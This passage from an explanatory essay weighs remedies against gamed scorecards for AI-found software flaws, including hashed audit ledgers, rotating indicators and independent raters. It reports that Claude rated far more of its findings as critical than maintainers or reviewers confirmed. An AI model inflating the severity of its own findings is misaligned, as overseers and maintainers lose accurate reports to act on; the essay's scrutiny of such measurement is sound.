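*Audits* let outsiders check the numbers. For each finding on its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Anyone can recompute the hash when the details come out, and a mismatch would show that somebody had altered them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) promises never to remove a hash, so the company can't quietly drop a finding that turns out badly. It also discloses that three totals fell in November after Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates, which is decent evidence that open records get corrected. However, a hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, and the Doing Business case suggests that an audit may come years after people have used the false numbers.

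*Rotating indicators* means changing what the scorecard measures before people learn to game it. It has the weakest support of these remedies and a serious drawback, because a scorecard needs the same measurement over several years to show a trend. For AI benchmarks, the kind of statistical linking Epoch AI uses can preserve a common scale when tests change, but there is no equivalent method for adoption shares and loss totals. One compromise is to keep the main indicators fixed and add a few surprise checks each year.

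Better evidence supports *separating the measurer from the measured*. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Similarly, Anthropic's own May figures show that reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the findings the model had rated that severe. Maintainers may have their own reasons to play down flaws in their code, but progress toward a target for critical flaws would clearly depend on who rates them.

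Scorekeepers are rarely fully independent of the parties they score. Anthropic engages the firms that review its findings, Moonshot ran its own hacking test, and the World Bank ranked governments that are also its shareholders. VulnCheck is independent of Anthropic but sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick points out. Outsiders also see less, since they can count Glasswing's open-source fixes but not the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with the same models and quietly patch in their own products.
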